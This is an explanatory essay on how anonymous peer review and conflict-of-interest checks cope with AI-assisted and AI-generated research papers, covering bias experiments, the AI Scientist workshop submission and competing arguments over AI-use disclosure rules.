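# Anonymous peer review and AI-written papers: the dispute over blinding, conflicts of interest and disclosure rules

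## How anonymous review works and what it assumes about authors

In peer review, independent experts judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. They write reports and usually recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and an editor or committee then decides. In many fields, reviewers do this without knowing who wrote the paper, so that the authors' reputations don't affect their judgment.

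Early reviewers nearly always knew who the authors were, according to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, a history of the subject. Sociology journals began to debate hiding authors' names in the 1950s, and the *American Sociological Review* became the first to make authors put their names on a detachable cover page, leaving only the title on the rest of the manuscript. Other social sciences and the humanities followed.

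AI systems now edit papers, write code for them and in some cases carry out the research. The named authors may therefore have done only part of the work, so hiding their names or checking them for conflicts of interest may no longer achieve what it used to.

The kinds of blind review differ in who sees whose name. The US standards body NISO standardized the terms for journals in its *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023). In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors don't see the reviewers' names. In double-blind review, neither side sees the other's name, but the editor who makes the decision sees both. Triple-blind review also hides the names from that editor. NISO uses "anonymized" instead of "blind" to avoid an ableist term, but the large computer science conferences have mostly kept "blind".

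### One submission, from upload to decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, runs its reviewing on a website called OpenReview. For the 2027 conference, authors had to enter their names and an abstract there by 11 September 2026. Every author needs a personal profile on the site, and nobody could join a paper's author list after that date. The program chairs, who run the review, can therefore connect each paper to named people from the start.

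The full paper was then due by 16 September, with no names in the text or supplementary files. If a name appears, the organisers reject the paper without a full review (desk rejection). Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, then write their reports without seeing who the authors are. ICLR lets authors post the same paper under their names on a public preprint server, so a reviewer may come across the names anyway.

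Area chairs rank between reviewers and program chairs. Each oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions. Whether they know the authors' names depends on the venue. ICLR defines its double-blind rule only in terms of authors and reviewers, so the rule does not settle whether area chairs may know the names. CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, states that outside reviewers do not know who wrote a paper but the committee member in charge of it does.

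On 29 October ICLR put the reviews online, without the reviewers' names. For the next two weeks anyone with an account could comment. Members of the public had to use their own names, while the authors replied anonymously. The reviewers and area chairs then conferred in private until 2 December. Authors learn the outcome on 9 December, after which ICLR reveals who wrote every submission, including the rejected ones. Authors who withdraw a paper after the submission deadline lose their anonymity at once. At NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, authors whose papers are rejected choose whether to make them public under their names. Both conferences call their procedure double-blind, but only at ICLR can a weak paper embarrass its authors.

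### Why venues hide names

The worry behind anonymous review is the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 term for the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. There is also a respectable argument for showing reviewers the names. A reviewer who knows who the authors are can put the work in perspective, and a long record of careful research is some evidence that the next paper is careful too. So it matters how strongly names sway reviewers.

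Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which saw authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers got three reviews instead of four. Reviewers who saw names bid on fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and favoured papers from top universities and companies in their bids.

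The researchers measured each paper's quality by the ratings from reviewers who had not seen names. Among papers of equal measured quality, a prestigious name raised the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who could see it, by a factor of 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top-50 university and 2.10 for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For example, multiplying the odds by 2.10 raises a 25% chance of a positive score to about 41%. For papers with a female author, the odds were 0.78 times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

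The experiment stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured scores and not acceptances. More seriously, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the statistical test behind these figures can, with high probability, report a bias that does not exist. If papers from large companies are somewhat better on average, two reviews will miss part of that difference because they measure quality only roughly (at WSDM the scores of the two blinded reviewers correlated at just 0.38). The missed part then appears in the results as an effect of the company's name. The way conferences collect bids and assign papers can add to the problem. The WSDM reviewers may still have been biased, but the odds factors are weaker evidence of it than they look.

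In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent every reviewer the same paper. Two members of the team had written it: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with some 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain any difference in how researchers responded to the two names. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript, which nobody had yet posted online or presented. Depending on the condition, they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. When a name was shown, it appeared either in the invitation and on the manuscript or on the manuscript alone.

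The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, because the name could not have influenced who agreed to review. Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 48% when it carried no name, and 23% when it carried Smith's. The shares recommending acceptance or only minor revisions were 10%, 24% and 59%, respectively.

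These effects are very large, but they come from one manuscript at one journal, with about as stark a contrast between authors as anyone could arrange. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that already named Inoua judged the paper more leniently, and the gap between his result and that of the fully anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained in full. In ordinary single-blind review, then, the evidence that fame helps is stronger than the evidence that obscurity hurts.

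*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other, partly because reviewing is noisy. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors and marked down those with Asian first authors. Male first authors did slightly better under both systems, and if anything more so when names were hidden. The researchers concluded that double-blind review is "not a cure-all", but that names add too little to the quality of reviewing to justify the risk of favouritism. This seems to fit the evidence as a whole. Hiding names removes one source of distortion, sometimes a big one, but leaves a good deal of noise and some other biases.

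### Keeping reviewers away from their colleagues' papers

Names also matter because of conflicts of interest, which are ties that could distort someone's judgement. A reviewer may work in the same department as the author, have written papers with them or have been their student. An author can have a conflict too, for example by owning shares in a company whose product the paper evaluates.

A reviewer who sees the names can notice a conflict of interest and step aside, but one who doesn't may never realise that the paper comes from a friend. In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, Tomkins and Heavlin (2017) list fewer chances to detect conflicts among the drawbacks of double-blind review. The American Economic Association gave much the same reason when it dropped double-blind review for its journals in 2011, along with the difficulty of keeping authors anonymous. At WSDM the effect looked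 modest. The system recorded a conflict for 47 of the 121 reviewers who could not see names and 59 of the 121 who could. This difference was not statistically significant, though software had found some of the conflicts by matching email addresses.

Organisers of double-blind conferences therefore check for conflicts of interest themselves. Authors and reviewers fill in profiles that list their employers, recent co-authors, doctoral supervisors and other close ties. Software compares the profiles and prevents a paper from going to any reviewer with a listed tie to one of its authors. A committee could not do this by hand at the scale of a large conference. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in a single round. The check depends on accurate profiles, so NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper if an author's profile is out of date. It covers only the people and institutions that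 somebody has entered.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Behind both the hiding and the checking lie some assumptions about authors that nobody had much reason to spell out until recently.

One assumption of anonymous review is that a person is responsible for each paper and has something to lose if it is bad. The ICLR program chairs make this explicit in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, where they write that authors who ask for a reviewer's time on a paper "should be willing to publicly associate themselves with that paper", whatever the decision. They use this argument to defend revealing the names on rejected submissions, which ICLR has done for years and which they now think is especially valuable because of AI.

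Another assumption is that this person understands the paper and can vouch for it. Reviewers do not normally rerun experiments or check every line of a proof. The ICLR chairs say that judging correctness can take a huge amount of work. Reviewers accept much of a paper, such as that the code did what the text describes or that a cited paper exists, because they believe somebody has already checked. The discussion with authors partly tests this belief. A person who did not understand the work would once have had trouble answering detailed questions about it, but an AI tool can now draft the answers.

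The third assumption is that writing a paper takes effort. No rule required this, but the effort limited how many papers people submitted without believing in them. The ICLR chairs argue that this limit is failing because AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" even for users who cannot understand or verify the main claims. They add that much of the growth in submissions came before such tools were good enough to matter, so AI is worsening an existing shortage of reviewers.

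Double-blind review does not test these assumptions, and in one respect it makes them harder to test, because it hides the author's reputation, which is partly a record of whether their earlier claims held up. Reviewers who know the author's name can use that record, but they can also misuse it, as the reports on Smith and Inoua's paper show. When the name is hidden, they have to trust every author equally to be competent and to have checked the work.

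### From spell-checking to an AI author

How far these assumptions fail depends on what the AI did. Many venues now ask for an AI-use statement, in which authors describe how they used AI tools. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues read the statements in 160 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). One statement mentioned AI only as part of the method under study. The researchers sorted the other 159 by AI's largest contribution and added an extreme case of their own.

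| Level | What AI did at most | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Helped with the text, or with tasks such as translation and literature search | "light language editing, readability polishing" | 61 |
| Coding | Helped with code | "debugging code" | 37 |
| Research help | Supplied ideas, analysis or feedback that the authors acted on | "feedback on conceptual framing, experimental design" | 37 |
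| Research agent | Did research work largely on its own | "setting up experiments, inspecting results" | 24 |
| AI author | Did everything, from the ideas to the text | An invented statement that AI tools wrote the whole paper | 0 |

None of the 159 statements reported using no AI. About 15% described an AI research agent, a system that plans or carries out research steps largely by itself. The counts may well understate what AI did, because they depend on what authors chose to report and because Leysen and colleagues placed vague statements at the lowest level the wording allowed. "Assist with writing this paper", for instance, can mean fixing commas or producing the entire draft.

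Papers on the first three levels are AI-assisted, meaning people directed the work and used AI for particular tasks. A paper on the last level is AI-generated. Papers produced with a research agent are harder to classify, because an author may have examined every step the agent took or may have read little more than the result. The assumptions about authors clearly hold for a paper whose grammar a model corrected. If an agent researched and drafted the paper, a named person can still take responsibility for it, but that person may have put in little effort, and the claim that they understand the work needs some evidence.

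Almost all venues with a policy on AI authorship refuse to list an AI system as an author, however much of the work it did. NeurIPS lets authors use any tool to prepare a paper, but because the authors take responsibility for the work, "agents and LLMs cannot be authors" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). Academy Review, a small journal, gives the usual reasons: an AI tool cannot take responsibility, declare conflicts of interest or be accountable for the work.

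Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, if a model plagiarises a passage or introduces a substantial falsehood, the human authors have violated the code of ethics and ICLR may desk-reject their paper. Even a wholly AI-generated paper must therefore have a human named in the submission system who answers for its errors, though the rule does not guarantee that this person has read the paper.

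## The view that reviewers should judge a paper without knowing what AI did

If a named person answers for every error in a paper, whatever tools were used, reviewers may not need to know about the tools. A venue could then handle AI use the way double-blind review handles names. Authors would report it to the organisers, reviewers would not see the report, and readers would learn of it on publication. Leysen and colleagues tentatively raise this possibility in discussing their experiment on AI reviewers. They advise only that venues consider keeping AI-use statements from AI reviewers. But they also ask whether "any reviewer, human or AI" should judge a paper by who or what took part in the research, and their reasons apply to people as much as to models.

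### The argument

Reviewers should assess a paper's claims and the evidence for them. Knowing who made a piece of work can change how people rate it. An AI-use statement gives reviewers this kind of information, so they will judge the paper better if they don't see it. The organisers can still collect the statement, since they need it to enforce their rules and they don't score papers. Area chairs are a harder case because they recommend decisions, and the statement could sway them too.

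Most researchers would accept the first premise, at least as an ideal. It has a less obvious problem, though, because reviewers have to take part of any paper's content on trust.

The premise about labels has good support where the label is a famous name, as the reviews of Smith and Inoua's manuscript showed. For AI use, the evidence is thinner and points both ways. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheong and colleagues in which human readers and two language models rated a news article slightly lower when one line stated that AI tools had helped to create it. They also cite Akpinar and colleagues, who showed machine learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by a language model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.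 Leysen and colleagues' own AI reviewers marked papers down only when the statement gave AI a large role. They know of no study that has tested the effect of such a statement on human reviewers, so the premise is plausible but untested for the people who do most of the reviewing.

Another argument for hiding the statement from reviewers is that organisers might get more honest answers. An author who expects a lower score for reporting an AI research agent has a reason to describe it as help with coding, even if reviewers would in fact be fair. That reason would disappear if reviewers never saw the statement. Some pressure to understate AI's role would remain, because authors may also care what readers think after publication.

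### Whether a tool is like a name

The most doubtful of the three premises is that an AI-use statement is just another label for who produced the work. Leysen and colleagues support it by comparing AI with junior colleagues. They ask whether a reviewer should think less of a paper because a master's student collected the data and a PhD student wrote the code, when the senior researcher could have done both. They answer that the reviewer should probably judge the data and the code, whoever produced them.

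Some venues already work this way. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, tells authors to leave the author contributions section out of submissions because it could identify them. Reviewers therefore can't see which author did what, and few people would think that a loss.

But reviewers of some papers do need to know who did the work. If a medical study depends on reading scans, it matters whether a radiologist or a student read them, and a reviewer who objects to the student is criticising the method. Whether an AI model read them matters for the same reason. A student also differs from an AI tool in ways that affect trust, because a student can explain what they did and has a reputation to lose, and supervisors have long experience of the mistakes students make.

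An AI-use statement can therefore both label a paper and describe part of its method. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, base their draft rule on the information about method. Authors would disclose AI use if a peer, "whether a reviewer or a reader", would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the research was done or how reliable it is. Spell-checking and polishing would generally need no mention. Under such a rule, a venue would have little to withhold from reviewers, because authors would report only what a reviewer might need.

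Weaver and colleagues also consider where a paper should disclose its use of AI. A separate statement is easy to find, but it singles AI out and may stigmatise it, whereas a description in the methods section treats AI like any other research tool. This suggests a more defensible version of the view, in which reviewers read about AI in the methods section wherever it is part of the method, but do not see a separate statement about its other uses. This compromise works for a paper in which a model labelled some images, but not for one in which an agent planned and ran all the experiments, because an honest account of the method would then reveal what blinding is meant to hide.

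### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The closest thing to a trial of this view took place at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative and unexpected results in deep learning. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had worked with several universities on the AI Scientist, a research agent that proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the team gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about forty ideas in two batches. The researchers picked three, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the code, figures or text.

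The three papers were among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and could decline to review such papers, but they did not know which ones were. They learned about the experiment only after they finished reviewing.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold. The successful paper tested whether penalising abrupt changes in a neural network's internal representations during training helps the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help, and reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result.

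The team then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand with the workshop organisers and the ICLR leadership. It did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before researchers had settled how to disclose and evaluate it. Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never made the final assessment that follows the reviews. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected the paper. The later journal version, Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), reports that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

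Lu and colleagues call the exercise an "AI scientist Turing test", but the workshop's bar for acceptance was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If all three papers had been average submissions, there would have been about a 22% chance that at most one would be accepted, so the result is consistent with the papers being average or well below average. People had also selected these three papers as the most promising.

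The experiment has a larger gap as evidence for hiding AI use. Nobody reviewed the same papers with AI use labelled, so we can't tell whether reviewers who knew would have been harsher. It does show that a venue can run a review in which the organisers know which papers used AI and the reviewers don't.

The team's own inspection is more informative because it found problems the reviewers had missed. Yamada and colleagues found in the code that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This puts the results in doubt, since a model trained on many of the test examples can look better than it is. The paper's interpretation of one of its graphs was also wrong, and its description of the central method was so unclear that readers could think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it applied to the input embeddings (the numerical form in which the network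 receives its data). The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake when summarising the method. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

The researchers want AI-generated papers to carry a clear label wherever they are public, but they leave open when to tell reviewers. Yamada and colleagues ask whether reviewers should first judge the work on its merits, to avoid bias, and Sakana AI calls this a difficult question. Revealing AI authorship after the decision would follow the practice for authors' names, which appear on a paper once the venue has accepted it. But a reviewer who would have asked to see the code, had they known, would find out too late to ask.

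A venue could also do both. Reviewers would enter a score, then see the AI-use statement, and could change the score only if they gave a reason. The area chair would see both scores. This would take reviewers some time, but it would preserve a judgement made without the statement, and the difference between the scores would give at least a rough idea of how much the statement matters to human reviewers.

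### Errors a reviewer cannot see

The overlapping data is an example of what most worries opponents of this view. If AI agents make serious mistakes that do not show in the finished paper, an agent's involvement is evidence about the paper, and hiding it leaves reviewers less able to judge. Lu and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea and faulty experiments among their system's failures, and a reviewer who has only the text will often miss both.

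Suppose, for illustration, that a fatal hidden error affects 10% of the experiments people run in some field and 30% of those AI agents run. A reviewer has two equally convincing papers, one on an experiment run by people and one on an experiment run by agents, and cannot check either. If the reviewer knows which is which, they can reasonably, and without prejudice, be 90% confident that the first is free of such an error and 70% confident that the second is.

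Leysen and colleagues anticipate the objection and accept that doubt can be justified, but point out that their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. They argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, the code and the data. A score should reflect the paper under review rather than the error rate of a group of papers. Double-blind venues already make this choice when they hide names, giving up the evidence in an author's record to keep out favouritism.

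This is a good reply to reviewers who mark a paper down as soon as they see the statement. It is a weaker argument for hiding the statement, because reviewers can't look harder at agent-run experiments without knowing which they are. On its own, it supports showing reviewers the statement and telling them to investigate. If the statement is hidden, someone else has to do the extra checking. The organisers could use the statements to choose papers for a code check and tell reviewers only what the check found. Or they could check every paper, which is closer to what Leysen and colleagues have in mind. They would use AI reviewers to test claims, reproduce results and find mistakes in references, and these checks should not depend on how the authors used AI.

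Either arrangement needs time and computing power. The workshop abstract for *The AI Scientist-v2* describes verifying AI outputs as "time-intensive". If a venue hides the statement and nobody does the checking, the venue has a reason for doubt but doesn't act on it.

How much reviewers lose by not knowing what AI did depends on the kind of paper. For a computer-checked proof, the authors write the argument in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone can run the program again. Reviewers still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the paper announces and judge whether it is worth proving. But they don't need to know whether a mathematician or a model found the proof to judge whether it is correct, because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what found it.

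An experiment is different when the reviewer never sees its data. The paper presents a table of results, but the reviewer usually can't see the failed runs, the discarded data or the code that separated training examples from test examples. Believing the table requires trusting that the experiment was run properly, so it matters who or what ran it. Authors who release their code and data reduce this dependence, provided that somebody looks at them.

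The objection would be decisive if agent-run papers contained far more hidden errors than human-run papers that look equally good. The workshop experiment can't show whether they do, because the team examined the code for its own three papers but not for the other forty. The system also ran on models from 2024, and current agents are much more capable. Until someone compares the code behind human-run and agent-run papers, it seems fair to say that AI involvement is a reason to check a paper, and that nobody knows how much it should count against one.

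### Whether reviewers have agreed to it

Another objection is that organisers owe reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, a say in how they spend their time. Some would gladly spend a day on a colleague's paper but not on one that a machine produced overnight, and a rule that hides AI use takes that choice away from them.

The workshop experiment took more care over consent than an ordinary venue would. The team had permission from the ICLR leadership and the workshop organisers, and approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. It submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, who could decline. It also asked the reviewers for permission to print their reviews, and left one out because the reviewer didn't answer. Still, the reviewers had agreed only to the possibility of being given an AI-generated paper, and did not know they were part of a test.

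*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) argues that anonymity, combined with an intent to deceive, threatens the trust that peer review depends on. It also notes that people are bad at telling AI-generated text from human writing, so reviewers can't protect themselves by guessing which papers used AI. But this threat comes from authors who conceal their use of AI. An organiser who knows which papers are AI-generated, and announces that some of them are, isn't deceiving anyone.

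Organisers could also respect reviewers' refusals without revealing anything about a particular paper. Reviewers would state in advance what they are unwilling to read, and the organisers, who hold the AI-use statements, would assign papers accordingly. Reviewers who refuse nothing would know that some of their papers may be AI-generated, but not which ones. The system would have to let reviewers refuse by level of AI use, because none of the classified statements in the ICLR 2027 sample reported using no AI, and a reviewer who refused any AI use would have had almost nothing to read.

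Under this arrangement, the reviewers who remain available for AI-generated papers may be more lenient towards them, and if many people refuse, the rest will have more work. The arrangement also depends on authors telling the organisers the truth. Critics who find this inadequate would rather send AI-authored papers to separate venues.

### What venues would have to change

Current rules mostly require authors to tell reviewers how they used AI. ICLR asks about AI use in its submission form, and organisers could withhold those answers from reviewers, but it also requires a section on AI use in the paper itself. PoPETs, a journal on privacy technology, asks authors in its 2027 policy for "full transparency towards reviewers upon submission".

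Wiley, a large publisher, is at best an uncertain precedent for keeping AI disclosures from reviewers. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, classifies Wiley's policy as one where authors disclose AI use in a cover letter that only editors see. But in the *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025), Wiley tells authors to describe AI use in the methods section, in a disclosure or in the acknowledgements.

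It is easy to remove a section from a submitted paper, as FAccT does with acknowledgements and competing interests, but harder to remove every trace of AI use. Leysen and colleagues replaced only the AI-use section of each paper, and in a few papers their AI reviewers detected another passage that contradicted the new section.

Li would let reviewers see the statement of AI use but forbid them to penalise authors for it. In 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies, Li found detailed duties for authors and almost no protection for those who comply. Only Wiley wrote that AI use is not grounds for rejection, and it put this in its guidelines for authors, not reviewers. Li wants every venue to put such a rule in its reviewer guidelines, explain how to read a statement, and give authors a way to complain. In Li's view, reviewers should not lower a score for any level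 of AI use unless they name a specific concern about the work itself.

Telling reviewers to disregard an AI label, rather than hiding it, lets them keep information that may help them find errors. But this works only if reviewers can ignore the label. Many venues chose to hide authors' names because they doubted that reviewers would manage to disregard famous ones. A complaint that a reviewer was swayed by the label would also be hard to prove. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which language models preferred answers labelled as human or expert work to answers labelled as AI work, but never mentioned the label when justifying their choice. Human reviewers may not mention it either.

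Boos (2026) proposes taking blinding further in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*. Software first strips a manuscript of names, affiliations and acknowledgements. Three AI models, running on the journal's own computers to keep the text confidential, then score it from 1 to 5 on method, statistics, clarity and citations. By default, a paper goes on to three human reviewers if its overall average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. The reviewers know that the paper has passed but don't see the scores, so that the scores won't influence their judgment. The editor sees both the models' and the reviewers' assessments, but learns who the authors are only on approving the paper.

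The proposal applies the reasoning about labels to editors and to the verdicts of AI reviewers. However, the details it removes from the manuscript are those that identify people. An AI-use statement in the acknowledgements would be removed with that section, while one in the methods section would stay. Boos has no pilot data yet and describes the pass mark as a working value. An editor who doesn't know who the authors are also can't notice that a reviewer is their friend, so the journal would have to rely on its software to catch the conflict.

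## The view that authors should state every significant use of AI

Authors usually describe their AI use in the paper itself, where reviewers, editors and later readers can see it. Most defenders of this practice think authors should say more than they do. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed accounts of AI use, and researchers to treat these accounts as part of the research rather than a chore. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarised in June, calls for mathematicians to disclose the tools, prompts and methods they used. Leung (2026), an editor at JMIR Publications, makes a similar case for medical research in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*. Leung compares the AI-use statement to a declaration of funding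 or conflicts of interest, which editors and reviewers need to evaluate a paper fairly.

### A disclosure rule that did little

Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had favoured disclosure for years without thinking it urgent. He came to think it urgent while serving on the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than its organisers expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of these without consulting outside experts, but the other half were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA requires reviewers to read only the first ten pages, as is common in theoretical computer science.

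Kretschmer suspects that such papers may explain the extra submissions. A 50% excess means that a third of all submissions were unexpected, which is close to the 29% (12 of 42) that he judged to be AI-heavy. But one committee member's pile is a small, non-random sample, and the judgement was his own. He has firmer evidence about one paper, whose authors admitted in their reply to the reviewers that a language model had written all of it and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether generated papers could get past human reviewers, and they planned to train their system on the reviewers' comments.

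SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be of any use. Authors who broke it rarely faced a penalty, and only a few of the well-meaning ones wrote enough to help a reviewer. He therefore argues for requiring more detail. That seems right for well-meaning authors, who may not have known what to write. The benefit is less clear with people who submit a paper they have not read. More questions won't make them honest, but they would have to lie where they could previously stay vague, and a committee can reject a paper for a lie much more easily than for vagueness. Kretschmer does not expect disclosure to solve the whole problem.

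### Credit and method

The program chairs of ICLR 2026 based their disclosure rule on the conference's code of ethics. As ICLR quotes it, the code requires that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged" and that contributors receive credit. This argument is odd when applied to a language model, because a model has no career that would benefit from credit.

The argument for disclosure is stronger when it concerns the people involved. Employers and prize committees read a paper as evidence of what its authors can do, and a proof idea that came from a model is not evidence of their ability. Other researchers are affected too, because a model may reproduce their ideas without naming them. Huiberts's *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* describes an optimisation program that its maker wrote with AI and advertised as written from scratch. Comments that the model,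 Claude, left in the code show that it had used existing programs as a direct reference. Readers who know that an idea came from a model have a reason to look for its real source. Authors can also do this themselves, and ICLR's sample statement for 2027 mentions a manual literature survey as one way.

AI can also get too much credit. According to Universiteit Leiden, press releases and blogs about AI results often lead people to overestimate the technology and underestimate the human contribution. An exact statement of AI use would help here too, because it would show readers which parts the authors did themselves.

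Huiberts thinks mathematicians who use AI should explain how they used it, as well as credit it. Papers in other sciences describe their methods, but mathematicians never had to, because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, thinking, talking at a whiteboard and writing up the result. That has changed now that some of them use a machine for part of the work. In her view, stating that a model proved Lemmas 1, 2 and 3 gives credit but does not describe a method, and a proper account could easily fill a page.

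One possible objection is that a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its authors found it. Kretschmer notes that proofs protected mathematics from the reproducibility crisis in psychology and medicine, where researchers could not repeat many published results. Huiberts answers that scientists always study their instruments along with their objects, as astronomers do with telescopes. This is a good reason to publish an account of how AI was used, but the account is more useful to readers who want to learn what models can do in mathematics than to a reviewer checking the proof.

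Reproducibility matters more directly in experimental work. To repeat a study in which a model labelled the data, researchers need to know the model, its version and the instructions it was given. The exact prompt lets readers check whether the authors' instructions nudged the model towards the labels they hoped for. It doesn't guarantee the same labels, since models can answer the same prompt differently and companies withdraw old versions. An AI research agent can work for hours from a single instruction, so the prompt alone reveals little about what it did.

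### Where a reviewer should look

Leung mainly argues that more disclosure would make reviewing faster, even though it adds text to the paper. If authors specify what AI did and where, and who verified the results, reviewers can concentrate on the parts that need their expertise.

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against disclosure statements, although he requires them from his own students. He argues that a statement does not help authors check their conclusions, and that reviewers have to check the evidence and references in any case. He also argues that people choose wrong model parameters and cite the wrong papers at least as often as AI does.

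Who is right depends partly on whether the AI-written parts of a paper contain more errors than the rest, which is an open question. Suppose a paper has ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem), a model proved two of them, and exactly one of the ten is false. A reviewer who has time to check two and picks them at random has a 20% chance of finding the error. If each of the model's lemmas is three times as likely to be false as each of the others, a reviewer who checks the model's two has a 43% chance. If all ten are equally likely to be false, the chance stays at 20% and the statement of AI use doesn't help. If the model's proofs are more reliable, a reviewer who checks them because of the statement has less than a 20% chance. The answer probably differs between fields and may change with each new model.

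Leung's request that authors state who verified the results doesn't depend on these error rates, because a reviewer who learns that nobody tested the code on incomplete data knows what to ask about, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A declared conflict of interest is informative because many papers have none. AI use now seems close to universal at ICLR, so a reviewer there learns almost nothing from a bare statement that the authors used it. Leung therefore wants authors to state what a tool did and not just that they used one.

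Authors also have a selfish reason to be precise. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis on why mathematicians avoid mentioning AI, advises authors to acknowledge ordinary use of a tool plainly, and to add a careful, specific sentence about intellectual contributions only if the tool made any. A reader told only that "we used AI" may assume that a model supplied the ideas when it only tidied the prose.

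### A record of how research is changing

ICLR also hopes that the statements will inform the community about how AI is affecting research. The counts that Leysen and colleagues drew from them are a promising early result, but they depend partly on what authors chose to report. More than a third of the statements mentioned only editing and similar tasks. ICLR lets authors leave out most of these uses, and others surely did. If that share rises next year, authors may be using AI more for editing, or they may only be more willing to mention it.

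Authors might also exaggerate a model's part in a proof if they expect to be rewarded for using AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that institutions may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake in hiring and funding. A record of authors' disclosures is therefore better for showing which uses exist than for measuring how common they are.

### From "any use" to two lists

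For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, whether to correct grammar, draft whole sections, suggest ideas, write code or analyse results. They had to disclose it in both the paper and the submission form, and failing to do so could lead to desk rejection. Reviewers and area chairs had to disclose their own use of AI in the same way, and the chairs who announced the policy disclosed that they had written the announcement without a language model.

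The rule was easy to remember, but it had no threshold and gave authors little idea of how much detail to provide. For 2027, ICLR kept the form and made the section in the paper mandatory, with model wording in the conference template. The section does not count towards the page limit, so authors lose no space by being thorough. ICLR also listed 28 research tasks, requiring authors to report AI use in 12 of them and only recommending it for the other 16.

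| Area | Authors must report AI that | ICLR recommends reporting AI that |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | helped develop theories or concepts, formulated mathematical claims, supplied key steps of a proof, helped write proofs | |
| Ideas | proposed or refined hypotheses | found topics or gaps, helped with brainstorming |
| Experiments | designed the methods or experiments or gave feedback on them, implemented methods | suggested experimental parameters, wrote or edited code |
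| Data | generated synthetic data, cleaned data, supported qualitative analysis, interpreted results | wrote survey questions, transcribed recordings |
| Text | helped with translation | drafted parts of the paper, improved readability, suggested a structure, title or keywords |
| Literature | | searched for information, found or summarised papers, formatted references |
| Figures and other products | | made or changed images, created other artifacts |

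Authors must therefore report asking a model to sharpen one hypothesis, but not having it draft their introduction. ICLR doesn't explain the choice, but a sensible reason is that reviewers can judge the prose whoever wrote it, whereas they can't see where a hypothesis or a proof step came from. However, writing and thinking are hard to separate. A model that drafts the discussion of the results will usually interpret them too, and authors must report using a model for interpretation.

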